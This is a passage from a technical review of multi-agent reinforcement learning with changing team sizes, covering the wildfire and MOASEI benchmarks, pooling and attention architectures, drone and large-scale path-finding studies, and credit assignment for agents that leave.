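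| Method | 3 × 3 grid, spread | 3 × 3 grid, spread and lightning | 4 × 4 grid, spread and lightning | Trained on 2 × 3, run on 3 × 3, spread and lightning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 7.5 | 80.5 | 149.4 | 5.0 |
| DICG | 6.0 | 40.8 | 74.4 | 25.3 |
| DGN | 5.5 | 31.6 | 64.2 | 27.2 |
| MOHITO | 3.0 | 47.2 | 33.9 | −4.6 |
| Rule: weakest fire first | 7.8 | 37.4 | 49.4 | – |
| Rule: strongest fire first | 7.3 | 13.9 | 80.6 | – |
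| Random | 4.5 | 0.9 | 35.5 | – |

On grids it had trained on, PLATO did far better than the other methods when fires both spread and started at random. When fires only spread, a simple rule did as well as PLATO on the 3 × 3 grid. MOHITO, the older method, did slightly worse than acting at random on the 4 × 4 grid. The *PLATO* and *MOHITO* papers share four authors, so unfamiliarity with MOHITO is unlikely to explain its result.

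PLATO's zero-shot results are mixed. When trained on the 3 × 3 grid, it beat the other learning methods on a 5 × 5 grid in all three settings with openness. When trained on the 2 × 3 grid and tested on 3 × 3, it led with lightning alone (80.8 against 60.6 for DICG) but did much worse than DICG and DGN in the hardest setting. Replacing its query network with one that has memory raised its score in that setting from 5.0 to 18.5, still below both DICG and DGN.

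The zero-shot tests changed the map size, the agents' positions and the number of fires, but all used three agents, as in training. The number of working crews still varied within episodes because crews repeatedly ran out of suppressant and left. On the 3 × 3 grid, the hardest setting averaged about 62 cases of an empty tank per 100-step episode. The experiments therefore give good evidence that PLATO can handle temporary absences in teams of three or six, but none added an agent beyond the training team. PLATO's theorem that the policy is well defined for any number of agents guarantees valid probabilities but does not guarantee good decisions.

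### A competition with changing teams

The wildfire simulation is part of *free-range-zoo*, a set of open-source environments. Patino (2026) describes the set and a competition built on it, the Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative (MOASEI). The set also includes a ridesharing environment, where drivers compete for fares and share a penalty for keeping passengers waiting, and a cybersecurity environment, where defenders and attackers lose and regain their connection to a computer network. The defenders must spend an action on monitoring to see the condition of the network's parts.

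The first MOASEI competition received four entries from eleven registered teams (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025, *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025*). Each entry ran 256 times across three configurations that the entrants had not seen. The main score was the average total reward per episode. In the wildfire results below, the third configuration is the most open.

| Policy | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 | Total |
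|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 5.27 | 6.53 | −0.39 | 11.41 |
| Graph network | 5.18 | 6.48 | −0.30 | 11.36 |
| Rule: smallest fire first | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 | 11.35 |
| Strategy refined by a language model | 3.75 | 3.97 | Crashed | 7.71 |
| Rule: largest fire first | 4.52 | 3.26 | −2.80 | 4.98 |
| Random | −1.23 | −2.38 | −4.27 | −7.88 |
| Do nothing | −2.54 | −4.20 | −6.00 | −12.73 |

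The two best entries had no statistically significant advantage over the rule of fighting the smallest fire. The organisers nevertheless credit graph networks with high adaptability when agents drop out. The graph network did about as well as a rule that ignores which agents are present, so this test may not require much reasoning about teammates. The only cybersecurity entry scored 1,516, against 1,374 for the best simple rule, but this difference was also not significant. The entry spent 7.9% of its actions on monitoring, compared with 2.8% for the rule, and made fewer repairs.

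The second competition, in May 2026, added a wildfire track in which the crews' suppressant capacity and range change. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight teams registered but only one submitted an entry, for ridesharing. The entry, DLC, plans routes for all drivers together and replans whenever a passenger appears. The organisers ran it for 213 episodes on six configurations, which varied the drivers' starting positions and the number and timing of passengers. Entrants had been able to train on three of the six.

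DLC completed 13.6 trips per episode, and the best greedy rule completed 15.4. Passengers waited about as long with DLC as with the greedy rule (24.1 and 25.5 steps), but their rides took 34.9 steps with DLC and 12.1 with the greedy rule. DLC won its track as the only entry. The new wildfire track received no entries, so the competition has not yet produced evidence about changing capabilities.

### When the best choice depends on who is present

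Bandit problems have no fires, maps or refills, so the effect of a changing population is easier to analyse. In *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, agents repeatedly choose among K options. Each agent has its own fixed average reward for each option, between 0 and 1, and the goal is to find the option with the highest total average reward across the agents present. All the agents share their observations and know who is present, so unlike the firefighters, they do not have to detect departures.

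Suppose a chain of shops is choosing between two promotions. Shops A and B each earn 0.6 on average with the first and 0.5 with the second, so the first is better, with a total of 1.2 against 1.0. Then shop C opens, and it earns 0.1 with the first and 0.9 with the second. The totals become 1.3 and 1.9, so the second promotion is now better, although nothing has changed at A or B. If C had replaced B, the totals would be 0.7 and 1.4, so the best promotion can change even when the number of shops stays the same. If all shops had the same averages, an arrival would multiply both totals by the same factor, and the best promotion would never change.

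The paper measures performance by *global dynamic regret*, which compares each choice with the best option for the agents present in that round:

R<sub>T</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>m</sub> [V̄<sub>t</sub>(best option at t) − V̄<sub>t</sub>(option chosen by m)].

Here V̄<sub>t</sub> is an option's average reward over the agents present in round t, and m indexes those agents. If the three shops keep the first promotion after C opens, each loses 0.63 − 0.43 = 0.2 per round, so regret grows by 0.6 per round. Like the transfer gap, regret measures the shortfall from the best result for the current population, but it sums this over time.

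In the main algorithm, each new agent m arrives with an estimate of its reward for each option and a bound P<sub>m</sub> on how wrong those estimates can be. The algorithm uses each estimate until the agent's own observations become more precise. For each option, it adds up the estimates for all the agents present, plus an allowance for uncertainty, and every agent picks the option with the highest total. The allowance makes the agents try options they know little about.

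If agent m stays for L<sub>m</sub> rounds after the one in which it arrives, then with high probability

R<sub>T</sub> ≤ 2 Σ<sub>arrivals</sub> P<sub>m</sub> + 2 Σ<sub>m: L<sub>m</sub> > 0</sub> min{L<sub>m</sub>P<sub>m</sub>, KP<sub>m</sub> + √(2KΛ<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>)},

where Λ<sub>m</sub> grows only logarithmically with the length of the stay. The first sum is the cost of newcomers' first rounds, when the only information about them is what they brought. The second is the cost of the rest of each agent's stay. An agent with accurate estimates adds a small cost in every round. For one with poor estimates, the cost of learning its rewards grows roughly with the square root of its stay.

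For example, 100 newcomers who each stay for one round, with errors of at most 0.1, add at most 20 to the regret. The paper also proves that in some cases with two options, such errors add at least 5 to the regret under any method that makes all agents choose together. Better algorithms therefore cannot remove the dependence on newcomers' errors in general.

Regret can stop growing if one option eventually stays clearly better than the others, regardless of which agents join or leave. This can happen in a large population, where a few newcomers barely change the averages. Once the algorithm has reliably identified that option, it makes no further mistakes.

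A second algorithm works without estimates from newcomers. It assumes that each agent has known features and that agents with similar features have similar rewards, so what the shops learned from A and B can help predict C's rewards. Observations stay useful after an agent has left. The bound on regret depends on how many dimensions the features have and how smoothly rewards vary with them. Reducing regret this way takes more computing time. The first algorithm's work in each round grows with the number of agents present, while the second's also grows with the number of observations the agents have ever made.

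## Policy networks that accept any number of agents

The bandit algorithms handle arrivals and departures by summing estimates over the agents present. A policy network needs a similar operation because its weights are sized for an input of fixed length, while the number of other agents varies. Several methods provide this, and designers often combine them. All of them remove the first cause of failure, a network with no place for another agent, but they differ in how much information about the number of agents reaches the later layers. A policy needs that information if the best behaviour depends on N.

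### Shared weights, padding and nearest neighbours

With parameter sharing, every agent i samples its action from the same policy π<sub>θ</sub>(a | o<sub>i</sub>), where θ is the set of weights and o<sub>i</sub> is the agent's observation. The number of weights therefore doesn't grow with the number of agents. Agents with identical observations have identical action probabilities, so designers often add an identifier to each agent's observation to distinguish them. This makes the policy depend on the number of agents again, since a network trained with eight agents was not trained on the identifier of a ninth.

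Even when agents share a policy, the length of o<sub>i</sub> grows with the number of agents if o<sub>i</sub> contains the agent's own features x<sub>i</sub> and a vector x<sub>ij</sub> for every other agent j. *Padding* keeps the length fixed by reserving slots for a maximum number of other agents and filling the unused ones with a constant. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, point out that a constant does not clearly mark a slot as empty. If the constant is −1 and a real coordinate can also be −1, an empty slot looks like an agent at the edge of the map.

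A *mask* removes the ambiguity. It holds a number m<sub>j</sub> for each slot, 1 if an agent occupies it and 0 if not, so that later layers can ignore the empty slots. For example, the network can average only over agents that are present:

z<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>h<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>,

where h<sub>j</sub> is the vector the network has computed for slot j. If the first layer has separate weights for each slot, the maximum remains a hard limit even with a mask.

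Another approach is to include only each agent's k nearest neighbours in its input. In *CoRL-MPPI* (2025), a method for avoiding collisions between robots, each robot's input lists the distance and direction of its goal and of its k nearest neighbours within sensing range, so the input's length doesn't depend on the number of robots. This suits tasks in which distant agents don't matter. In the one-bit game, though, a player that observes only its two nearest neighbours has the same input in a team of three as in a team of ten, so it cannot tell whether p should be 1/3 or 1/10.

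### Why the order should not matter

If two identical drones trade places, the situation is the same, and every other drone should act as before. A network that takes a list of neighbours as input does not guarantee this, because each position in the list has its own weights. Seven neighbours can be listed in 5,040 orders, and the network has to learn from experience that they all describe the same situation.

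A function f is *permutation invariant* if reordering its inputs never changes its value; for example, f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) = f(x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>). Sorting neighbours by distance is one way to get this property, but when two neighbours at nearly equal distances change rank, their data jump to different input slots although the neighbours have hardly moved. Sums and averages are also permutation invariant and avoid these jumps.

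Invariance is only appropriate for interchangeable agents. If one neighbour carries the water and another the ladder, the network must distinguish between them. The usual solution is to include each neighbour's role in its features, so that swapping two agents with different roles changes the input. Similarly, Lamenza and colleagues' critic attaches a learned label to each number to identify the drone it came from.

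### Sum, mean, maximum and attention

*Pooling* combines any number of neighbours into one vector. A network φ first turns each neighbour's features into a vector, an operation ⊕ combines the vectors, and a second network ρ chooses the action:

z<sub>i</sub> = ⊕<sub>j</sub> φ(x<sub>ij</sub>), π(a | o<sub>i</sub>) = ρ(x<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>i</sub>).

The usual choices for ⊕ are the elementwise sum, mean and maximum. All three are permutation invariant, and neither φ nor ρ needs more weights when the number of neighbours grows.

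*Softmax attention* is a weighted mean. As in PLATO, the network computes a query q from the agent's own features and a key k<sub>j</sub> for each neighbour. It also computes a value v<sub>j</sub>, the information that the neighbour contributes. With d as the length of the keys,

α<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>q·k<sub>j</sub>/√d</sup> / Σ<sub>l</sub> e<sup>q·k<sub>l</sub>/√d</sup>, z<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>.

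The weights α<sub>j</sub> add up to 1, and the network can learn to give more weight to a neighbour on a collision course than to one moving away.

If every neighbour has the feature 1 and φ leaves it unchanged, the mean and the maximum are both 1 whether there are three neighbours or six. Attention also outputs 1, because it gives each of three neighbours a weight of 1/3 and each of six a weight of 1/6. The sum doubles from 3 to 6, which is an input ρ has never received if the network trained with at most three neighbours.

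The one-bit game shows the harm this can do. Suppose each player receives a 1 for every other player, and a network trains on teams of two, three and four, where the best probabilities of picking 1 are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The network then runs in a team of seven, where each player receives six 1s and the best probability is 1/7.

With mean pooling the input is always 1, so the policy must use the same probability for every team size. The best compromise for the three training sizes is about 0.34, which wins 20% of games in a team of seven. With sum pooling the inputs in training were 1, 2 and 3, and the network can learn the right probability for each. In a team of seven the input is 6, and the policy's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates. If it continues the straight line through the last two points, the probability falls by 1/12 for each additional neighbour and reaches 0 at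 six neighbours, so nobody picks 1 and the team never wins. A real network might extrapolate differently, and the training data do not determine how.

The output of attention can depend on the number of neighbours if the list also contains an entry that is always present, such as the agent's own vector. If this entry has the value 0, each neighbour has the value 1, and all scores are equal, the output for n neighbours is n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three and 0.86 for six. The output rises with n but stays below 1, so it moves less far outside the training range than the sum does.

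| Pooling | Input to ρ in training (1, 2, 3 neighbours) | Input with 6 neighbours | Probability of picking 1 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, maximum, or attention over neighbours only | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Sum, continued in a straight line | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention with a fixed entry, continued in a straight line | 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Best possible | – | – | 0.14 | 0.40 |

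The last design does perfectly here because the best probability, 1/(n + 1), happens to equal 1 minus the attention output. In a task where the right response grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, a linear function of the sum would be exact, and the attention output would flatten out too early. The choice of design therefore determines how the policy extrapolates.

A mean, a maximum or attention over the neighbours alone generally gives the same output if an exact copy of every neighbour joins, so the policy cannot distinguish the original crowd from the doubled one. Designers can also provide the count directly, either as an extra input or through a *hypernetwork*, a network that generates the weights of another. The policy then has the count but must still extrapolate to sizes it has not trained on.

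Averaging can also lose differences between agents. Neighbours at positions −1 and +1 have the same mean position as two neighbours at 0. A φ that outputs each neighbour's position and its square prevents this particular loss, because the two means are then (0, 1) and (0, 0). *Bi-level Mean Field* (2025) criticises plain averaging for ignoring differences between agents and so losing precision.

### Graph networks

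A graph network applies pooling repeatedly. Each agent is a node, and edges join agents that can observe or affect each other. In every layer, each agent combines its own vector with messages from its neighbours 𝒩(i):

h<sub>i</sub>′ = f(h<sub>i</sub>, ⊕<sub>j∈𝒩(i)</sub> g(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)).

The functions f and g are the same for all agents and edges, so the network runs on a graph of any size. After two layers, an agent's vector also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. Graph-based Policy Learning uses this type of network to predict teammates' actions, and *Q-MARL* (2025) applies such message passing to large-scale multi-agent learning. *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes formation control as another use.

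If edges join only agents within a certain range, the number of messages each agent receives depends on the density of agents, not directly on N. Ten robots on a 10 × 10 grid and a thousand on a 100 × 100 grid have, on average, about the same number of neighbours each, so even a sum of the neighbours' messages stays roughly within its training range. If the thousand robots were on the 10 × 10 grid, the sums would grow a hundredfold.

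### The value network

The centralised critic has the same problem during training. *Bi-level Mean Field* notes that concatenating the information of many agents makes a critic's input excessively long. Pooling and attention solve this for the critic as they do for the policy.

*Value decomposition* is another approach. It replaces the value of a joint action with a combination of the individual agents' values, in the simplest case the sum Q(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(o<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>), which has a term for every agent present. Each agent can then maximise its own Q<sub>i</sub>. In *VAST*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues observe that the leading decomposition methods of the time could handle only a few agents in most tasks. They suggest that combining all agents' values in one step becomes a bottleneck, and they decompose the value over sub-teams instead.

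*Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, by Benjamin and Abate, cites a 2024 conference paper by Gao, Nie and Wang, *A Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach Based on Value Function Decomposition*. Value decomposition mainly helps training scale. Each agent acts on its own Q<sub>i</sub>, so whether it can run in a larger team depends on the input of its Q<sub>i</sub> network. The decomposition does not determine whether the agents will cooperate well in that team.

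### What these designs replaced

An older solution was to train a separate policy for every team size. *Relative Distributed Formation and Obstacle Avoidance with Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used such policies as teachers for a single student policy, which was meant to regroup the robots when some lost their connection. Lamenza and colleagues describe a more recent drone system that switches between policies for different team sizes whenever a drone is lost. Training, storing and selecting these policies takes effort, and designers have to decide in advance which sizes to cover.

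Policy networks were already using lists of nearest neighbours and attention over agents by 2021. Long and colleagues (2020) combined attention with training in progressively larger teams, then tested copies of the trained policies at twice the largest training size. Recent work still uses these methods but often trains one network on many team sizes at once, so it doesn't need separate policies or a way to switch between them.

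A policy network that accepts a new number of agents may still perform poorly with that number. Most recent tests do not compare it with the best baseline, a policy trained with that number of agents.

### Eight robots with two neighbours each

Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, trained three robots to move the centre of their formation to a target while keeping set distances from each other. Each robot receives laser range readings, the distance and direction of two neighbours and of the nearest obstacle, and information about the target. The input length is the same for any team size because a robot never receives data about more than two neighbours.

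A safety filter checks every action by predicting the robot's movement over the next few steps, and it overrides actions that would lead to a collision. In the revised version of the study, the experimenters ran the policy with up to eight robots, for 100 episodes at each team size.

| Robots | Goals reached | Time ran out | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (as in training) | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 0 |
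| 5 | 91% | 9% | 0 |
| 6 | 79% | 21% | 0 |
| 7 | 76% | 24% | 0 |
| 8 | 70% | 30% | 0 |

The absence of collisions is mainly evidence that the filter works. With three robots, two other learning methods also had no collisions when they used the filter, although they reached far fewer goals. Without the filter, the proposed policy collided in 1.4% of its trials in an empty environment.

No policy was trained with eight robots for comparison, so the drop in goals reached does not measure a transfer gap. Dawood and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the conservative filter and to unfamiliar situations in which robots block each other's way. Crowding alone can cause a drop this large. The original team of three reached 71.4% of its goals among eight static obstacles and 71.3% among four moving ones. A team trained with eight robots might therefore also run out of time often.

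### Drones trained in teams of one to eight

In the study by Lamenza and colleagues, drones must fly within 20 metres of every sensor on the ground to collect its data. A mission has between 1 and 36 sensors and fails if unfinished after 500 seconds. Each drone receives the relative positions of the nearest uncollected sensors (up to 12) and the nearest other drones (up to seven). The network processes the sensors and the drones separately with masked attention, then averages over the entries that are present. If there are none, the output is a vector of zeros.

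Lamenza and colleagues trained on teams of one to eight drones. Each drone contributes its own experience, so a step with eight drones produces eight times as much data as a step with one. To compensate, they drew team size N with probability proportional to 1/N, so 37% of training episodes had one drone and only 4.6% had eight. Compared with drawing all sizes equally often, this raised the success rate by three percentage points on average and by 9.7 points for a single drone.

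The baseline was an ordinary network that fills empty slots with −1. By the end of training, both networks succeeded in nearly all missions. The attention network reached a sustained 90% success rate after 5.3 million steps, compared with 9.8 million for the baseline, and finished missions 7.2 seconds sooner on average. But when a drone flew alone, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower with the attention network than with the baseline.

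In the next experiments, drones failed permanently at random during missions. With a failure probability of 0.2% per drone and step, the policy trained without failures still succeeded in 99.7% of missions, the same rate as when no drones failed. Adding failures to training gave no consistent benefit. A harsher test started with five drones and raised the failure probability up to 1. The success rate of a policy trained only with five drones fell sharply, while that of a policy trained with one to eight stayed high. At a probability of 1, four of the five drones are gone after the first step and the last must fly alone, which only the second policy had practised. Its success supports training on many team sizes, but the test included no size outside its training range.

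Lamenza and colleagues ran both the attention network and the padded baseline with up to 20 drones. Missions generally got shorter as drones were added, and the attention network remained faster. But the padded baseline also worked with 20 drones, because each drone's input still listed only the seven nearest drones. The researchers acknowledge that this stable input may explain the result. Adding drones would also shorten missions under many policies, and the researchers had no policy trained with 9 to 20 drones for comparison.

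A further test varied how many neighbours the same trained attention network received. The table shows mean mission times in seconds for selected team sizes, with failed missions counted as 500 seconds.

| Neighbours each drone receives | 1 drone | 2 drones | 3 drones | 8 drones | 12 drones | 20 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest only | 118.8 | 147.6 | 47.0 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Up to 7 | 118.8 | 148.9 | 84.5 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 15.5 |
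| Up to 19 | 118.8 | 148.9 | 84.5 | 24.6 | 17.6 | 15.1 |

With 20 drones, the network could take input from 19 neighbours although it had trained with at most seven, and the extra neighbours slightly shortened the missions. This fits the pooling example, since averages stay in the range seen in training when the list gets longer.

The results for smaller teams show that a policy can accept and train on every team size and still perform far below the best possible at some of them. Three drones took 84.5 seconds when each had full information about the others, but 47.0 seconds when each had information only about its nearest neighbour. The policy with full information was therefore at least 37 seconds slower than the best possible for three drones, a size included in training. A success rate about eight percentage points lower would be enough to explain the difference. Two drones also took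 longer than one, although a pair could match a lone drone if one flew as if alone and the other kept out of the way. Each network comes from a single training run, so another run might do poorly at different team sizes.

### Path finding with up to 20,000 agents

In *lifelong multi-agent path finding*, agents move on a grid without colliding, and each gets a new destination as soon as it reaches the last one. The score is throughput, the average number of destinations reached per step. Early learned methods ran a separate network calculation for each agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) reports that two of these methods, PRIMAL and PRIMAL2, were tested with up to 1,024 and 2,048 agents, respectively.

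Choe's policy has no list of agents at all. It calculates each step's moves in three stages:

1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on a grid, processes a map of the obstacles, agents and current traffic. It gives each cell scores for waiting and for moving in each direction. This network has 39,615 weights, and its computing cost depends on the area of the map.
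2. Each agent combines these shared scores with the shortest routes to its own destination. It considers the next four steps and obtains a probability for each possible next move.
3. Since a cell can hold only one agent, a joint calculation lowers the probability of moving to cells that many agents want. It does this in repeated rounds, and their number is fixed in advance.

Choe trained one policy for warehouse-like layouts and another for irregular ones, both on small maps with at most 140 agents. Choe then ran each policy on larger maps not seen in training, where 10,000 agents filled 17–26% of the free cells. The table compares the policies with the best competing method on each map.

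| Map | Choe's throughput | Best competitor's throughput | Choe's time per step | Competitor's time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42.31 | 42.79 (WPPL) | 8.4 ms | 1,809 ms |
| Sorting centre | 44.20 | 44.25 (WPPL) | 7.7 ms | 1,315 ms |
| Berlin | 32.99 | 30.02 (SILLM-DG) | 8.7 ms | 300 ms |
| Paris | 33.17 | 30.89 (SILLM-DG) | 8.7 ms | 311 ms |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 54.19 | 54.80 (LLLG) | 5.8 ms | 1,869 ms |
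| Random, 20% obstacles | 47.52 | 45.90 (LLLG) | 7.2 ms | 1,883 ms |

None of these comparisons is with the same policy trained on 10,000 agents. They still provide some evidence about whether the policy's strategy transfers, because WPPL and LLLG plan routes for the agents actually present and so have no transfer gap. A policy that could run on the larger map but had no effective strategy there would be unlikely to match them. How far all the methods are from the best possible throughput is unknown.

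Choe also examined how the agents coordinate. Two policies, one trained to look four steps ahead and the other one step, were tested in a small warehouse with 400 agents. The probability that neighbouring agents in narrow passages tried to move towards each other was 4.34% with the four-step policy and 7.16% with the one-step policy, and throughput was 9.17 and 8.38 respectively. In one passage, the four-step agents moved almost entirely in one direction, while the one-step agents entered from both ends and had to turn back. This one-way convention appeared with more agents than the policy had trained with.

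The joint calculation in the third stage also matters. When Choe removed it and retrained the policy, throughput with 12,000 agents fell from 54.47 to 27.85 on a random map with 20% obstacles, but by only 2.4% on one with 10% obstacles.

The policy handles large numbers of agents better than it handles crowding. On a 256 × 256 map, it had the highest throughput of the methods compared at 16,000 agents, more than a hundred times the training maximum. Throughput declined abruptly in extremely dense settings, in tests of up to 20,000 agents on the same map. Choe suggests that agents competing for the same cells then form linked groups across large parts of the map, and that the fixed number of rounds is too small to resolve all their conflicts. Allowing more rounds recovered part of the loss. The design also requires a central computer that has complete map and traffic information at every step,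 whereas the policies for robots and drones run separately on each machine.

### Copying one agent's policy

The replication study by Takahagi and colleagues, which copied one policy from a team of four, includes, at least for small teams, the reference that the other three studies lack. The game's details also make the study a test of sum pooling.

A manager gives each agent an instruction map with 1 in every cell where the agent should collect objects and 0 elsewhere. Each agent also receives the sum of all the other agents' maps. In a team of four, no cell in this sum can exceed 3. In the test with eight agents, two were assigned the whole area and six the lower half. For each of the first two, the sum was 7 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half, so the network received values more than twice as large as any in training. The maps of collected objects show that these two agents still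 concentrated on the upper half, where fewer agents were working. The network therefore extrapolated well enough to preserve this behaviour, but without rewards for the larger teams there is no way to tell how much the extrapolation reduced performance.

The copies also divided the work differently from the original team. Agents with their own policies tended to specialise in different parts of a shared region, while the copies spread evenly across it. This loss of roles is consistent with the copies' lower reward in a team of the original size. In teams of three, the copies earned more reward than agents trained from scratch but collected no more objects, which suggests that they collided less.

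Retraining from a copied policy needed much less training than starting again. A team of five that started from copies earned 149.1 after 5,000 episodes, more than a new team earned after 50,000. The copied team's reward peaked after 20,000 episodes and had fallen to 150.0 by 50,000, which Takahagi and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting.

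## Training while agents arrive, leave or are created

Even when a policy network accepts any number of agents, most training procedures assume that the team stays the same. Much of the difficulty is in *credit assignment*, working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a reward. An agent that leaves before the team earns a reward may get no credit for helping to earn it.

### Credit for an agent that has left

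Suppose two robots, A and B, are in a locked room. A can use the last of its battery to unlock the door. A then shuts down, and B walks out two steps later, which earns the team a reward of 10. If A waits, the team immediately earns 1 for a small item in the room and the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, unlocking the door is worth 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 10 = 8.1 and waiting is worth 1.

If A learns only from its own experience, it records unlocking the door as a single step with no reward. The learning algorithm gives that action a value of 0, so A learns to wait. The correct calculation adds the value of the situation A leaves behind. That situation, with the door open and B alone, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the team, so unlocking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

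The omission does less harm when departures are accidents. In their drone study, Lamenza and colleagues used a training target for failed drones that included only the reward from the last step. They found no evidence that this hurt learning, probably because the failures were random. At the highest failure rate in training, 0.2% per drone and step, about 0.2% of the targets lacked the later rewards. That lowers the value of every action by about the same proportion, so it hardly affects which action looks best. In the locked room, only unlocking leads to a shutdown, so the omission does change which action looks best.

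Replacing an agent can also distort the credit given to the agents that stay. *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of two robots covering two landmarks. If a slow robot replaces a fast one, the team's return can drop even if the other robot repeats the same action. For example, the return might fall from 10 to 6, and the remaining robot might then raise it to 8 by moving towards the landmark the fast robot used to cover. Compared with the old team's return, the move looks like a loss of 2, but it raised the new team's return by 2.

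The paper's method is meant to exclude the effect of the replacement from the credit for the action. It assumes that, given the history, the current action does not cause the change in membership, though replacements may still be more likely in difficult states. The locked room violates this assumption because A's own action makes A leave, so A should get credit for what follows.

### Placeholders for absent agents

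The usual fix keeps departed agents in the data. When A shuts down, it enters an *absorbing state*, a placeholder observation that stays the same until the team's episode ends, whatever action A chooses. A no longer affects anything, but its record continues until the team earns the reward of 10, so the value of unlocking is 8.1. The number of agents is now formally constant, so algorithms for a fixed team work without modification.

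*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the drawbacks of using a placeholder, called an absorbing state, for absent agents. A fixed-length critic needs input slots for the largest possible team. If agents can create others, designers may not know that maximum and have to guess a large one. Once more than half the team has dropped out, absent agents take up more storage and communication than those still present. The placeholder is also the same whether the team goes on to win or lose, so the critic's training targets for it vary widely.

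Placeholders also make the critic's task harder to learn. To isolate this effect, the experimenters trained networks to average up to ten random numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. An ordinary network had ten inputs, with zeros as placeholders in random positions. It learned more slowly when there could be more placeholders. An attention network, which received only the real numbers, did better and was less sensitive to how much the quantity of numbers varied.

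As with padding, the placeholder must lie outside the range of real values. When the experimenters used 0.4, the network could not fully learn the task.

### A critic for the agents present

MA-POCA, the alternative in the same paper, has a critic that applies attention only to the agents present at each step. It learns from returns of the form

G = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + … + γ<sup>n−1</sup>r<sub>t+n−1</sub> + γ<sup>n</sup>V(agents present at step t + n).

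The agents present at step t + n may differ from those present at step t. In the locked room, V takes both robots as input before the shutdown and only B afterwards, so A's last action is credited with the value of B's position.

To separate one agent's contribution from the others', MA-POCA subtracts a baseline, which is the expected return given what the other agents observed and did, averaged over the actions the agent itself might have taken. If A currently unlocks the door half the time, its baseline is (8.1 + 1)/2 = 4.55. Unlocking gets a credit of 3.55 and waiting gets −3.55, so A becomes more likely to unlock the door.

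The experiments compared MA-POCA with COMA and PPO. COMA has the same kind of baseline as MA-POCA but a fixed-length critic with zeros as placeholders, while in PPO each agent learns from its own experience. Each method had ten training runs on each of four tasks. In two tasks the team stayed constant, and MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA. In the third, Baton Pass, an agent collects food and presses a button that creates the next agent. In the fourth, Dungeon Escape, one of five agents has to run into a dragon. Both disappear, but the dragon drops a key that a teammate can use to escape.

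MA-POCA learned much faster than COMA in the last two tasks, and its results varied less between runs, although COMA eventually found the best policy too. The PPO agents at first escaped about half the time, when one of them happened to run into the dragon, but their reward fell as they learned to avoid it. MA-POCA's small lead with constant teams probably comes from its use of attention, which does not depend on the order of the agents. Its much larger lead in the last two tasks suggests that placeholders slowed COMA down. The agents had trained with these arrivals and departures, and no test ran a trained policy in a larger team.

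### Credit assignment in the wildfire simulation

*Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) reviews the assumptions behind credit assignment methods, including a fixed set of agents, a fixed set of tasks, stable rewards, and similar outcomes whenever an agent repeats an action in the same state. When agents join or leave permanently, all of these assumptions fail except the fixed set of tasks. Temporary absences only complicate them, because the agent's record is interrupted rather than ended. Changes in the tasks make rewards unstable, since an agent may earn nothing for work on a canceled task.

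Two standard algorithms, DQN and MAPPO, trained for 160,000 episodes on the wildfire simulation, which had a 3 × 3 grid and started with three crews and two medium fires. In 250 test runs, both algorithms earned the most reward when nothing changed and the least when agents, tasks and capabilities all changed. When the environment was open to such changes, training took about 1.2 times as long to converge, and the training losses fluctuated more.

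Saleh Abadi and Soh have only indirect evidence for their conclusion that openness directly causes credit to go to the wrong actions. A crew that is refilling its tank cannot fight fires, and new fires bring new penalties, so even the best policy would earn less. A less predictable environment also makes losses noisier, even when the credit is correct. The comparison between MA-POCA and COMA comes closer to testing the claim, because the two methods differ mainly in how the critic treats absent agents.

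The review also cites a coverage task in which removing one agent raised the completion time by about 50% and removing two nearly tripled it. A team of three that divided its work perfectly would slow down about as much, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the agents coordinated badly.

The wildfire experiments used padding and masks to give the algorithms fixed-size inputs and outputs. Saleh Abadi and Soh call this a workaround and expect much worse results if the number of agents has no upper limit.

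### Training on many team sizes

Training on a different team size in each episode gives a policy practice with many sizes. Lamenza and colleagues drew small teams more often to offset the extra data that large teams produce. With this sampling, each of the eight sizes would supply 12.5% of the data if all episodes lasted equally long.

Late in training, however, teams of one and two each supplied more than 12.5% of the data and teams of five to eight each supplied less, possibly because larger teams had learned to finish sooner. Another approach is to draw all sizes equally often, store the data separately for each size, and sample equally from each store. This also raised the success rate, but by less.

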